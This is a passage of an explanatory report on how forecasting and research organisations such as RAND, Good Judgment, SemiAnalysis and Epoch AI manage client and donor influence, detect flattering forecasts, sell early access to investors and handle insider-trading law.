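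That money comes from many agencies. RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* lists about $85 million of spending under awards from the defence secretary's office, or 15% of RAND's income. Air Force awards account for at least another $54 million, or 10%. Losing either funder would hurt, but RAND could survive it, whereas it could not have survived losing the Air Force in 1948. The Air Force's centre also has its own line in the defence budget, so Congress can see if the Air Force tries to cut the centre's funding. The request for fiscal 2026 was $32.4 million, according to HigherGov's *RAND Project Air Force*.

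Gifts once made up less than 3% of RAND's income but have become much more important. Contributions were $9.9 million in the accounts that the 2020 article used, $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $96.7 million in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure partly reflects the timing of pledges, because RAND records the full value of an unconditional multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it.

Donors restricted $71.9 million of the 2025 contributions to particular purposes or periods. RAND has reduced its reliance on government money partly by relying more on a single donor, who owed about 68% of the outstanding pledges, or roughly $35 million.

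RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics. It says it uses gifts and endowment income for projects that are "either too new or too urgent" for its usual clients. For example, three donors gave $1 million for research on "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in public life. Buying such a study is probably not part of any government agency's job.

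Donors can also influence which subjects RAND studies. The Charles Koch Institute, which favoured a more restrained foreign policy, gave $2.9 million for a RAND centre on US grand strategy.

Gifts with conditions don't necessarily help with general costs either. In 2025 RAND's total income exceeded its spending, but its unrestricted spending exceeded its unrestricted income by $13.3 million, before some accounting adjustments. It could absorb the shortfall because its board had set aside $209.8 million in investments, enough to cover four to five months of spending. An organisation with such savings can also withstand losing a client. The auditor approved the accounts but found a material weakness in RAND's financial controls, and RAND had to correct its 2024 figures.

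### Quality standards, review and publication

RAND introduced its research standards in 1997 and last revised them in 2022. *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* groups them under six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Legitimacy includes independence and avoiding conflicts of interest. RAND gives guidance on applying the standards at the start of a project, during it and when reviewers examine the finished product.

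The review at the start is probably the most useful one for commissioned forecasts. A reviewer could ask why a forecast of AI's effect on jobs stops in 2030, or why it counts only jobs that disappear entirely. Changing either choice after the experts have given their forecasts would mean asking them again.

The standards still leave a lot to judgement. The "relevance" standard might require a team to change its questions, data or methods as circumstances change. This makes sense if a new AI model overtakes the one in the study, but a client might ask for the same change because it disliked the early results. A group that adopted this standard should record each change, who asked for it and whether the team had already seen results.

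RAND trains staff to avoid conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires disclosure, according to its *Research Integrity*. It names the funders of its published research. Most of its research is unclassified, and RAND says most of its public documents since 1998 are free to download. Its catalogue lists more than 20,000 products going back to 1946.

This is a much better publication record than most consultants have. But readers can't tell from a large public library how often a client kept an awkward study private. They could judge that only if RAND published the share of completed studies it releases, preferably for each major client.

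RAND has shown that it can publish findings that disappoint a powerful funder. In 2018 it published a study of more than 500 pages on the Gates Foundation's programme to improve teaching. The foundation had supported the programme and paid for the evaluation. RAND found that the programme had failed to improve graduation rates, teachers' effectiveness or the retention of the best teachers.

### The dispute over Viet Cong morale

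RAND's work in the Vietnam War is a less encouraging example. Mai Elliott, who conducted interviews for the project, describes it in her history *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010).

In 1964 the Defense Department wanted to know what motivated the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. RAND began interviewing prisoners and defectors, and eventually completed about 2,400 interviews. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who led the early work, found a disciplined movement whose members believed in their cause. This suggested the war would be very hard to win.

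Leon Gouré then took over the project and paid more attention to the effects of air power. He reported that bombing was damaging the guerrillas' morale and that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for attracting the attacks. The Air Force, still RAND's most important sponsor, welcomed these findings. Gouré briefed senior officials, including the defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

Some of Gouré's colleagues thought he was choosing the evidence that suited his argument. The interviews were also easy to misread, because prisoners had reasons to say what their captors wanted to hear, and defectors were likely to have had lower morale than those who stayed. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, studied the interviews and concluded that the Viet Cong were far from giving up. RAND eventually removed Gouré from the project, but his optimistic reports had already circulated while the United States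 was expanding the war.

The Air Force didn't need to dictate Gouré's conclusions. He seems to have believed them, and officials were more willing to listen to them than to Zasloff and Donnell's. A sponsor can have a lot of influence just by giving one researcher more attention than another. AI companies and governments could do the same with forecasters who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous.

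RAND's long-term funding didn't prevent the problem, but its researchers were free enough to argue with each other, and Kellen could check Gouré's interpretation against the original interviews. A forecasting group could copy this by giving a panel's raw forecasts and written reasons to an analyst who has no contact with the client. The analyst would need to finish before the client acted on the results. The episode is weaker evidence about RAND's present safeguards because it happened about 30 years before RAND introduced its written standards.

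### Open Philanthropy and RAND's AI work

RAND faced a dispute in 2023 over funding from Open Philanthropy. Politico reported in December that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on subjects including AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order, issued in October, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests.

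Critics saw a private donor gaining influence over federal policy through a trusted think tank. They also worried that officials were focusing too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on AI's existing harms. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had previously used funding from Open Philanthropy to found CSET, the Georgetown think tank that started INFER.

RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed recommendations to the order but denied that Open Philanthropy had influenced them. Even if that is true, the money could still have mattered. A donor who funds more research on AI catastrophes increases the number of experts who can advise the White House on them, without any of those experts having to change their mind to please the donor. Experts on other subjects, such as AI and employment, may have less time and staff to prepare proposals.

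Open Philanthropy published its grants to RAND, so journalists could find them and ask RAND about them. Disclosure didn't settle whether the money had influenced RAND's recommendations, because nobody could know what RAND would have recommended without it. The grants gave RAND some independence from its government clients but exposed it to suspicion of influence by a donor that doesn't answer to voters or Congress.

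### What a group of 20 to 50 people could copy

A small group could adopt RAND's reviews and disclosure rules without using much staff time. If someone outside each project had spent five working days reviewing it, Epoch's 13 paid projects and consultations in 2025 would have required 65 days of review, less than a third of one employee's working year. The reviewer might sometimes have to come from another organisation, because in a group of 20 almost everyone may know the client or have helped with the project.

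RAND's full administrative structure would be too expensive for a small forecasting group. RAND spent $112.8 million on management and fundraising in 2025, or 21% of its total spending. The same share of Epoch's $5 million would be about $1 million, roughly the cost of four employees. Such a group would do better to copy the few rules that deal directly with clients.

A forecasting group could ask a regular client for a multi-year framework agreement, with a separate order for each study. The agreement could settle publication rights for every study before either side knew any results. It should also include a minimum annual payment. Otherwise the client could keep the agreement in force but stop ordering studies after the first one it disliked.

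The FFRDC rules on ending a relationship are also worth copying. A sponsor that decides to leave must tell the other agencies that use the centre and give them a chance to take over. A forecasting group could ask a major client or donor for a year's notice, which would give it time to find a replacement. It could also build up savings. RAND's would cover four to five months of spending, and a group with Epoch's 2025 budget would need about $1.9 million to match that.

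Becoming an FFRDC is a much less realistic aim. An agency has to show that existing organisations can't meet its needs as effectively, which would be hard when RAND already works on AI. It normally has to announce the plan at least 90 days in advance, and it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work. If a new centre uses Defense Department money, the agency must also report to Congress and wait 60 days. The staff would need security clearances and secure offices to make full use of the access an FFRDC gets, and an organisation of nearly 2,000 people can bear those costs more easily.

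A small group could become more dependent even if it found a willing sponsor. If one agency paid for most of a 30-person group's work, the group would be in a similar position to RAND in 1948. RAND's sponsor was unusually patient, and RAND owes much of its present independence to the many other clients it found later.

A small group might instead work as a subcontractor to an FFRDC. RAND passed about $1.16 million from one $16.4 million Defense Department award to other organisations in fiscal 2025. A forecasting group could, for example, run a panel on public information as part of a larger study while the centre's staff handled the classified evidence, so the group would not need its own secure facilities. It would need a written right to publish the panel's forecasts, because the sponsor's restrictions on the centre could otherwise also apply to the subcontractor.

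## Firms that sell forecasts from skilled forecasters

Good Judgment Inc and its competitors sell probabilities, which buyers can check against what later happens. Few other kinds of paid research give clients this way to catch a firm that tells them what they want to hear. Checking works much better for forecasts about next year's elections than for forecasts about the long-term effects of AI.

### From research tournament to subscription

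When the IARPA tournament ended in 2015, Tetlock and Mellers had a tested method and a list of people unusually good at using it. Good Judgment still draws on that list and finds new people through Good Judgment Open, a free site where anyone can forecast. According to the company's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024), its superforecasters come from the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 people who took part in the tournament project or used the site.

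Good Judgment sells a subscription called FutureFirst, which covers more than 70 questions. The company updates the forecasts daily, adds comments from the forecasters and supplies a data feed that a bank can connect to its own models. Clients in finance nominate questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will reach a peace deal.

Clients can nominate questions, which gives them some influence over what the forecasters study, but all subscribers see the same probability. If one bank wants a high probability of peace and another wants a low one, Good Judgment can't please both. Subscribers can also order custom forecasts, which lack this protection against favoring a client because one client pays for the forecast and may be the only one to see it.

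It also sells private and public workshops and a self-paced online course. Of these products, training poses the least risk to the company's independence, because a forecasting workshop doesn't produce conclusions that a client could try to influence.

The company's advertising relies heavily on the original research. Mark Steyvers, a decision scientist at the University of California, Irvine, found that superforecasters were as accurate 400 days before an event as regular forecasters were 150 days before it. An investor could make a lot of money with a 250-day lead. But Steyvers compared superforecasters with other forecasters in the project, and a bank would want to know how superforecasters compare with its own analysts.

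### Who pays the other firms and what they publish

Bridgewater, the hedge fund on Epoch's client list, has sponsored public contests with cash prizes on Metaculus, partly to find recruits. Big hedge funds "keep trying to hire superforecasters", according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Sponsors looking for talent have good reason to want honest scoring.

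Hypermind, a French company, runs prediction markets in which traders compete for client-funded prizes without risking their own money. Cultivate Labs sells the software for such markets and leaves the forecasting to its customers. It makes no forecasts that it could skew, but a customer's employees may hesitate to give their boss's favourite project only a 20% chance of success.

Alexander's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes a complaint in a yearly review of the field that most forecasting sites, with the exception of Cultivate Labs, burn investors' money or donations or turn into casinos. Alexander also reported that Google DeepMind had hired the Swift Centre to predict some features of its AI models, and that OpenAI had hired forecasters for similar work but kept the details secret.

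| Firm | Who pays | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good Judgment | Subscribers, clients with custom questions, trainees | Good Judgment Open and some reports |
| Metaculus | Sponsors, clients with private platforms, donors | Public questions and their combined forecasts |
| Hypermind | Sponsors of questions and prizes | Prices on its public markets |
| Cultivate Labs | Organisations that use its software | Whatever those organisations release |
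| Swift Centre | Organisations with a decision to make | Some forecasts, such as one on global coal use |

### From a client's worry to a probability

Suppose a pension fund owns shares in an American chip company and worries that the government will cut off the company's sales to China. The forecasting firm and the fund first have to turn this worry into a question so that forecasts can be scored. They might settle on "Will the US Commerce Department publish a final rule before 1 July 2027 that bans the company from selling its best current chip to China?"

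The client has the most influence when the question is being worded, and needs it because only the client knows which event would hurt it. But setting a later deadline or removing the word "final" from the question would raise the probability. Mistakes in wording can be as damaging as deliberate choices. Metaculus once asked when there would be a war between great powers, which it defined as the ten countries with the largest military budgets. Russia's invasion made Ukraine spend so much on defence that it entered the top ten, so a war already under way met the definition.

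The firm then chooses forecasters, perhaps adding specialists on China at the fund's request. Each forecaster gives a probability with reasons, reads the others' reasons and revises. The client may send documents or questions during the discussion. The firm should record a full set of forecasts before passing this material on, so that everyone can see how it affected the forecasts.

Next, the firm combines the forecasts. If five people answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 65%, their mean is 30% and their median is 25%. The original Good Judgment team gave more weight to people with better records and to recent forecasts. It also pushed averages away from 50%, because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and the plain average tends to be too cautious. One common formula replaces the average *p* with

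*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*).

With *a* = 2, 30% becomes about 16%. A firm that chose *a* after seeing the forecasts could change the answer a lot without changing anyone's forecast. It can avoid that temptation by choosing the formula in advance and using it for every client.

Finally, the firm writes a report explaining the number. The fund could ask for more emphasis on the reassuring arguments, and it usually decides who else reads the report. If it orders several custom forecasts, it can show its trustees only the ones it likes.

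### The survey on the origin of COVID-19

Good Judgment's survey on the origin of COVID-19 is unusually useful because the published report shows when the client intervened and what happened next. The report names the client as John Halstead and mentions his PhD, but it doesn't include his reasons for commissioning the survey or the price he paid.

More than 50 superforecasters started discussing the question on 1 December 2023. They divided their probability between natural zoonosis (a naturally infected animal gave the virus directly to a person), an accident connected with biomedical research, and anything else. On 21 December, Good Judgment sent the forecasters Halstead's questions about their assessments and his request for reactions to several studies and articles.

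| Date | Natural zoonosis | Research accident | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December 2023 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Days after the feedback | 67% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 23 February 2024 | 74% | 25% | 1% |

Alexander called the feedback "a potential route by which clients could bias the results". He imagined a client who favoured the laboratory theory sending the panel a list of arguments for it. He thought it was good that the forecasters saw more arguments, but wrote that the probabilities never quite returned to their earlier level.

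Alexander's last point conflicts with the report's figures, in which zoonosis finished one percentage point above where it began. He may have been looking at the period before a late rise in the graph. He suggested that this rise came from the announcement on 18 February that the zoonosis side had won a public debate on the virus's origin.

Halstead's reading list was also more balanced than the one Alexander imagined, with four items on each side, but a balanced list can still shift a panel's forecasts in one direction. The four papers supporting zoonosis had appeared in *Science*, *Cell* and *Nature Medicine*, so many of the forecasters had probably seen or read about them. The items supporting a laboratory accident included a Substack post, a preprint and a presentation to a World Health Organization advisory group. If these were less familiar to the panel, they would have had more effect,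 which would explain the drop of six points.

The later recovery is good evidence, though not proof, that the feedback did little lasting damage. Without the feedback, the panel might have ended at 78%, or at 70%. Good Judgment could have tested this by sending the feedback to only half of the forecasters and comparing the two groups.

The combined figure also doesn't show how deeply the panel disagreed. Ten of the 54 people who gave probabilities thought a research accident was the most likely cause, and the answers formed two clusters that persisted through ten weeks of discussion. The panel mostly agreed on how often animal viruses infect people, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had behaved as an authoritarian government would in any crisis or as people covering up an accident.

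The report doesn't describe how Good Judgment combined the forecasts. When forecasts fall into two clusters, the method can affect the result more than the feedback did. For example, if 44 people had forecast 85% and ten had forecast 25%, the mean would be 74% but the median would be 85%.

Alexander wanted more detail on the forecasters' reasoning, but he worried that a full transcript would make them afraid of saying something embarrassing. The forecasters had written more than 750 comments, and the report links to a separate file of commentary. A firm could publish forecasters' reasons without their names. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that surveyed experts on the same two theories, kept registration and payment separate from the survey to keep answers anonymous.

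Halstead seems to have shared the result, since a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, thanks him for pointing out the report. It is impossible to know whether he would have shared the opposite result. Good Judgment deserves credit for publishing the date of his feedback, his reading list and the drop that followed, since Alexander could hardly have criticised the feedback otherwise.

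The panel's conclusion cannot be scored for accuracy. The forecasters said they would change their minds if someone found the infected animal host or records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA that unmistakably matched the virus, though such evidence may never be found.

### How scoring exposes flattery

Most forecasting firms measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

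(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters averaged 0.081 on FRI's test, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Suppose the forecasters believe there is a 30% chance of the ban on chip sales, but the firm reports 10% because the pension fund wants to keep its shares.

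| Outcome | Score for 30% | Score for 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ban happens | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| The ban doesn't happen | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average if the true chance is 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The flattering forecast does worse on average, but on this one question it has a 70% chance of getting the better score, so the client would need to score many forecasts to detect the flattery.

If the true chance is *q* and the firm shades its forecast by *d*, its average score gets worse by *d*². A client comparing the shaded forecasts with honest ones needs roughly

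16*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With a true chance of 30% and shading of 20 percentage points, that is 84 questions. A subscription service with 70 questions open at a time, most of them resolving within months, could reach this number in about a year. Shading of five points would take 1,344 questions to detect, so scoring is a good defence against crude flattery and a poor one against slight flattery.

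A few bad forecasts can also go unnoticed in a firm's overall record. If a firm skewed five of every 100 forecasts by 20 percentage points, its average score would worsen by only 0.002, a tenth of the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5. To find the skewed forecasts, an auditor would have to score each client's questions separately. But custom forecasts are usually private, and a client who wanted reassurance is unlikely to publish forecasts that were skewed to provide it.

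### AI questions that resolve too late

Good Judgment's reputation depends on questions that resolve, and many of the most important questions about AI will resolve only after decades or never. A firm that sold one ten-year AI forecast a month would need seven years to sell 84 and another ten to learn the last result. By then, anyone who had slanted the early forecasts might have retired. The forecasts also wouldn't be independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI could make most of them wrong at once.

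Scores are even less useful for forecasts of human extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance and another gives it 5%. The first will get a slightly better score if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to score either of them if it doesn't. A firm whose client wants a low number could therefore give a forecast that is much too low without getting a worse Brier score.

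Firms can partly avoid this problem by asking about the near future of AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had Hypermind's forecasters predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022). Anyone relying on the same forecasters for 2040 could see within a year that they had greatly underestimated progress on this benchmark. But a good one-year record wouldn't have shown that they could predict how AI will affect employment or war.

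Questions about the past could provide longer tests. Three co-founders of xAI launched Epochal on 24 November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026). Its first product, Time Portal, gives AI agents an archive of nearly thirty years of the web so that they can practise forecasting without looking up the outcome. In one sample question, the agent has to judge, as of the end of 1995, whether a computer could beat a chess champion.

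Researchers could use such an archive to score 20-year forecasts immediately. The scores would be misleading if the underlying model had learned the outcomes in training, which is hard to avoid when the training data includes most of the web. Even a test without this problem couldn't include a close precedent for highly advanced AI.

### What AI forecasters do to the price

In July 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. For $8, its system took five minutes to produce a forecast of 7%, with an explanation and 212 cited sources. Preseen, a competitor, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording is read. Alexander estimated that a human team would charge tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of work. At $8 each, a client could buy 2,500 AI forecasts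 for $20,000.

The discount matters because the best machines are no longer much less accurate than people on ordinary questions. That July, Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer edition of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time any AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The 15% forecast scored a poor 0.72, though an event with a 15% chance should happen about once in seven tries.

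A single contest depends heavily on luck, so Metaculus's separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Metaculus sells its professionals' forecasts, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a clearer win for them.

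In the same results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A client who picks a cheap bot without checking its record could easily get a much worse forecast than one from Good Judgment.

The Economist, in the article behind Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), raised the question of whether forecasting accuracy has a limit that neither people nor AI can pass. If it does and both are close to it, human firms can't win back clients by becoming more accurate. They can't compete on price at $8 either, so they would have to compete on something else.

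Good Judgment tells subscribers that its reports let them "see behind the curtain" in a way AI forecasts can't. This is a weak selling point now that FutureSearch supplies reasons and sources with its answers. In August 2026, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presented forecasts and reasoning from three companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Help with wording the question is probably worth more to a client than seeing the reasoning, although AI can presumably learn to do that too.

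Cheap forecasts also change how clients can apply pressure. A client who could afford only one human panel had to accept its answer, but can now spend $800 to run 100 versions of a question and show its board the most convenient result. Low prices also make it easier to detect forecasts skewed to please clients. For about $670, an auditor could buy AI forecasts on 84 of a firm's past questions and compare them with the firm's own to check whether the firm favoured the answers its clients wanted. The AI systems would have to use only information from before the outcomes.

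Firms with human forecasters may keep unusual questions longer than routine ones. After talking to people at FRI, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that machines have caught up on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how machines' performance declines on other types. One such type is the conditional forecast, for example how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one side wins the election, so nobody can score the forecast for the other result. If these firms lose their routine questions to machines, they will depend more on questions like this, where a Brier score is least likely to reveal that a forecast was skewed toward the answer the client wanted.

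## Paid AI analysis for investors

Investors pay for AI analysis mainly so that they can trade before other people learn the same thing. An investor may therefore want to keep even an ordinary number private for two weeks, whereas an AI company or a government may want to hide a result because it is embarrassing.

### From newsletters to private calls

Newsletters are the least tailored of these services, because every reader gets the same text. Epoch AI's newsletter is free and had 10,300 subscribers at the end of 2025. Its readers have to work out for themselves what the findings mean for any company's shares. Citrini Research, which belongs to Citrinitas Capital Management, writes for traders and promises that the trade will always be clear.

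SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI infrastructure, publishes a free newsletter and sells subscriptions to institutions. Its Core Research service provides weekly reports, and extra ones after important events such as a new export control, in which it works out what the news means for particular companies' earnings. Detailed data models cost extra, including one that estimates how many silicon wafers the chip manufacturer TSMC starts processing for each customer and one that covers data centre capacity site by site. Epoch gives away much of its own data on data centre capacity. Artificial Analysis, which publishes free rankings of AI models, also sells more detailed results to subscribers.

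SemiAnalysis doesn't list a price for Core Research. It asks potential customers what they are trying to decide, and its sales staff then quote a price. This presumably lets it charge more to a fund with billions of dollars at stake than to a small one.

Forecasting groups work more closely with investors when they advise them on retainer or do commissioned research. Bridgewater's AIA Labs, the part of the hedge fund that develops AI for investing, bought consultations from Epoch in 2025 and 2026. Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought research in 2025 on how far companies could scale up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. If the gains from this training were about to run out, demand for chips might weaken. Epoch also published a free analysis that year of how far reasoning models could scale, which gave the public at least some of the answer.

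Investors have reason to prefer a retainer to a single report, because an estimate of chip supply can be out of date within a month and a retainer lets them ask for a new one. Under Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services*, Epoch has no duty to update its advice.

Expert networks sell the most private service, a call between an investor and someone who knows an industry from the inside. GLG, one of the largest networks, requires its experts to keep clients' questions confidential. Confidentiality matters because a fund that asks five people about one memory manufacturer reveals what it may be about to trade. GLG's experts also give the client ownership of anything they create for the project. Epoch keeps ownership of such work when it sells a call directly, but an Epoch analyst who took the same call through GLG might be unable to reuse it.

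Some expert networks sell private interviews, but Third Bridge's *Compliance Policy* allows the company to record an interview and decide for itself whether to publish it, so its clients are buying something closer to a subscription to a library of interviews.

### An estimate that subscribers see two weeks early

SemiAnalysis advertises early access to news. It says news travels from the supply chain to Wall Street, and offers subscribers a place "at the second stop, not the last".

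Suppose a research group discovers that a shortage of parts will reduce a chip company's shipments. The group tells its subscribers on 1 March and the public on 15 March. The company's shares trade at $100 and will be worth $90 once everyone knows. Each subscribing fund owns a million shares and sells them all.

| | One subscriber | Twenty subscribers | Everyone learns on the same day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
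| Average price each fund gets | $100 | $94 | $90 |
| Loss each fund avoids | $10 million | $4 million | None |
| Loss all the funds avoid | $10 million | $80 million | None |

Whoever buys the funds' shares loses what the funds save. A pension fund that buys at $100 on 2 March has lost 10% by the middle of the month. With twenty subscribers, their selling lowers the price before the public release, so the first buyers lose the most, and someone who buys on 14 March pays close to the right price.

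The table also shows why these firms sell to many clients but not to everyone. If each fund pays 1% of what it saves, the group earns $100,000 from one subscriber and $800,000 from twenty. A client who wants exclusive access would have to make up the $700,000 difference. In practice the fees would be far lower, because nobody knows in advance which report will move a share price.

SemiAnalysis also sells Core Research to large cloud companies and chipmakers, some of which gain from it without trading. A cloud company that hears about a chip shortage first can reserve the remaining chips, and a smaller rival that waits for the free version may find none left. Most officials would lose little from a two-week delay, unless they were about to decide on an export control.

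The delay also creates a problem if the group finds a mistake in its estimate on 8 March. Subscribers who have already sold would prefer the group to publish the original estimate a week later, because they could then buy the shares back cheaply. The group should correct the estimate for everyone at once, even though this will annoy subscribers.

The University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence is a precedent for selling early access to research. Thomson Reuters paid the university more than $1 million a year for the right to distribute the results. The company sent them to ordinary clients five minutes before the public, and to some high-speed traders two seconds before that. In 2013 it suspended the two-second advantage during an investigation by New York's attorney general. The arrangement helped pay for a survey that everyone could eventually use, and the five-minute delay mattered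 very little to economists.

Epoch's retainer is less troubling than selling early access. Clients get fast answers because an analyst works on their questions, which doesn't delay Epoch's public databases for anyone else. That would change if Epoch held back new data so that clients could see it first.

### When an investor wants other people to believe a forecast

Mistakes cost investors money, so they have good reason to want bad news early and to stop paying an analyst who is often wrong. This argument for having investors as clients is strongest before a fund has bought anything. Once it holds shares, it profits if other people become more optimistic about them, whether or not those people are right. A fund that has shorted the shares (sold borrowed ones) profits if other people become more pessimistic. Analysts at Wall Street banks publicly praised shares they privately disparaged,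 which led to a settlement with US regulators in 2003.

A fall in the shares of Micron, a memory manufacturer, in June 2026 shows how quickly such a profit can appear. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cut one type of memory in its next server rack from 55 terabytes to 28. Micron's shares fell 13% that Friday, their worst day since April 2025, according to 董's *“黑色星期五”的导火索？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A fund that had shorted $10 million of Micron shares at Thursday's close could have made $1.3 million in a day. On Monday the shares rose 8% to $935 in early trading, according to *Micron Rockets 8%, Western Digital Surges 7%, SanDisk Pops 6%* (Moadel, 2026). A fund that had waited until then to close its short would have made less than half as much.

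The report may not have caused the whole fall. Micron had dropped 7.7% the day before, and Invezz (2026) attributed that week's selling of chip shares to a disappointing forecast from Broadcom, another chip company. Micron had also risen more than 735% in a year, so its shareholders had large gains to protect.

Investors also seem to have misread the number. The cut didn't affect high-bandwidth memory, the more specialised kind placed beside AI chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected memory manufacturers to supply only about 60% of the low-power memory that Nvidia wanted. If Nvidia was using less because it couldn't get more, the cut was a sign of a shortage, which tends to raise Micron's prices. SemiAnalysis replied that nothing in its analysis was pessimistic.

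Critics accused SemiAnalysis of repeatedly spreading negative stories about Micron. One pointed out that it had criticised samples of Micron's high-bandwidth memory in January, when the shares cost about $430, and that the shares had since passed $920. The rise is weak evidence that SemiAnalysis was wrong, because the share price could have doubled even if the samples were slow. Nvidia approved Micron's memory on the day of the June fall, which is better evidence that any problem was temporary.

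A group advising investors has to watch for pressure to publish as well as pressure to stay silent. Epoch AI's preference for public results and full editorial independence makes sense with most clients. But an investor who already holds a position might accept both conditions, choose a question whose answer they expect to move the market, and ask only for a convenient release date. Epoch could protect itself by setting the date before the client sees a draft and asking the client to disclose any large position in the companies concerned.

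### Confidential information and the law on insider trading

Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and "non-public" if the market hasn't yet had a chance to learn it. Having such information isn't a crime, but US law forbids people to breach a duty of confidentiality by trading on it or by passing it on for personal gain. Someone who trades on a tip can also break the law if they know it came from such a breach.

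Investors may legally combine public facts with private details that aren't important on their own. Counting the cooling units in a satellite photograph of a data centre is legal, even if the result is worth millions, but asking an employee there for the same number may be illegal.

The US Supreme Court set the rule on personal gain in 1983, in a case about Raymond Dirks, an analyst. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance group, had told Dirks that the company was committing fraud. Dirks investigated and told his clients, who sold their shares before the public knew. The Court ruled for Dirks because his sources had wanted to expose the fraud and hadn't gained from telling him. Experts who take calls for a fee would find this defence much harder to use, because they gain from talking.

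Suppose an analyst tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and finds that it matches the best models while using a tenth of the chips. The next day, a hedge fund pays the analyst to discuss chip demand. If the analyst uses the test result to predict that demand will fall, and the fund then sells Nvidia shares, both could be in legal trouble. This is true even if the analyst never names the model or its developer, because a confident change of opinion can reveal enough for the fund to trade on.

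In 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release and also advised Bridgewater. There is no public evidence that it passed anything it learned from the testing to Bridgewater. Epoch's consulting terms require it and the client to protect each other's confidential information, but the protection of an AI company's secrets also depends on Epoch's separate agreement with that company. The simplest precaution would be to keep anyone who has seen an unreleased model off investor calls until the model is public.

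Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 has made such leaks easier to profit from. Before the listing, someone who learned that a new Claude model was disappointing had no simple way to bet against the company. Now an early benchmark score or a delayed release could affect Anthropic's own share price.

Between 2010 and 2012, US prosecutors brought a series of cases against people who sold information through expert networks, and many of the cases concerned chips. Primary Global Research, a network in California, had connected hedge funds with employees of the chipmakers AMD and TSMC, the computer company Dell and the electronics manufacturer Flextronics. The AMD employee received more than $200,000. The TSMC employee passed on data about orders and shipments, and the Flextronics employee described Apple's iPad before Apple had announced it. Another of the network's consultants, Winifred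 Jiau, gave hedge funds the financial results of the chip companies Nvidia and Marvell before their release. A judge sentenced her to four years in prison in 2011.

In the largest case, prosecutors in 2012 charged Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, who had met the neurologist Sidney Gilman through GLG. Gilman billed about $1,000 an hour. He oversaw safety in a trial of an Alzheimer's drug and told Martoma about poor results before they were public. SAC made or saved about $275 million by trading on them. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014. Gilman cooperated with prosecutors, who didn't accuse GLG of wrongdoing.

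Gilman's position was uncomfortably similar to that of an outside evaluator of AI models. The companies developing the drug trusted him with unpublished test results even though he wasn't their employee, and investors wanted to talk to him because he was involved in the trial.

Expert networks now have detailed rules against this. Guidepoint bars its experts from disclosing important non-public information or the secrets of current and past employers. Third Bridge generally doesn't let experts discuss their current employer. Third Bridge's rule is easier to enforce, because a compliance officer can recognize an employer's name but may not know which shipment figure is secret. Guidepoint also makes its experts solely responsible for deciding whether they may take part, which is a weak safeguard because they are paid only if they do.

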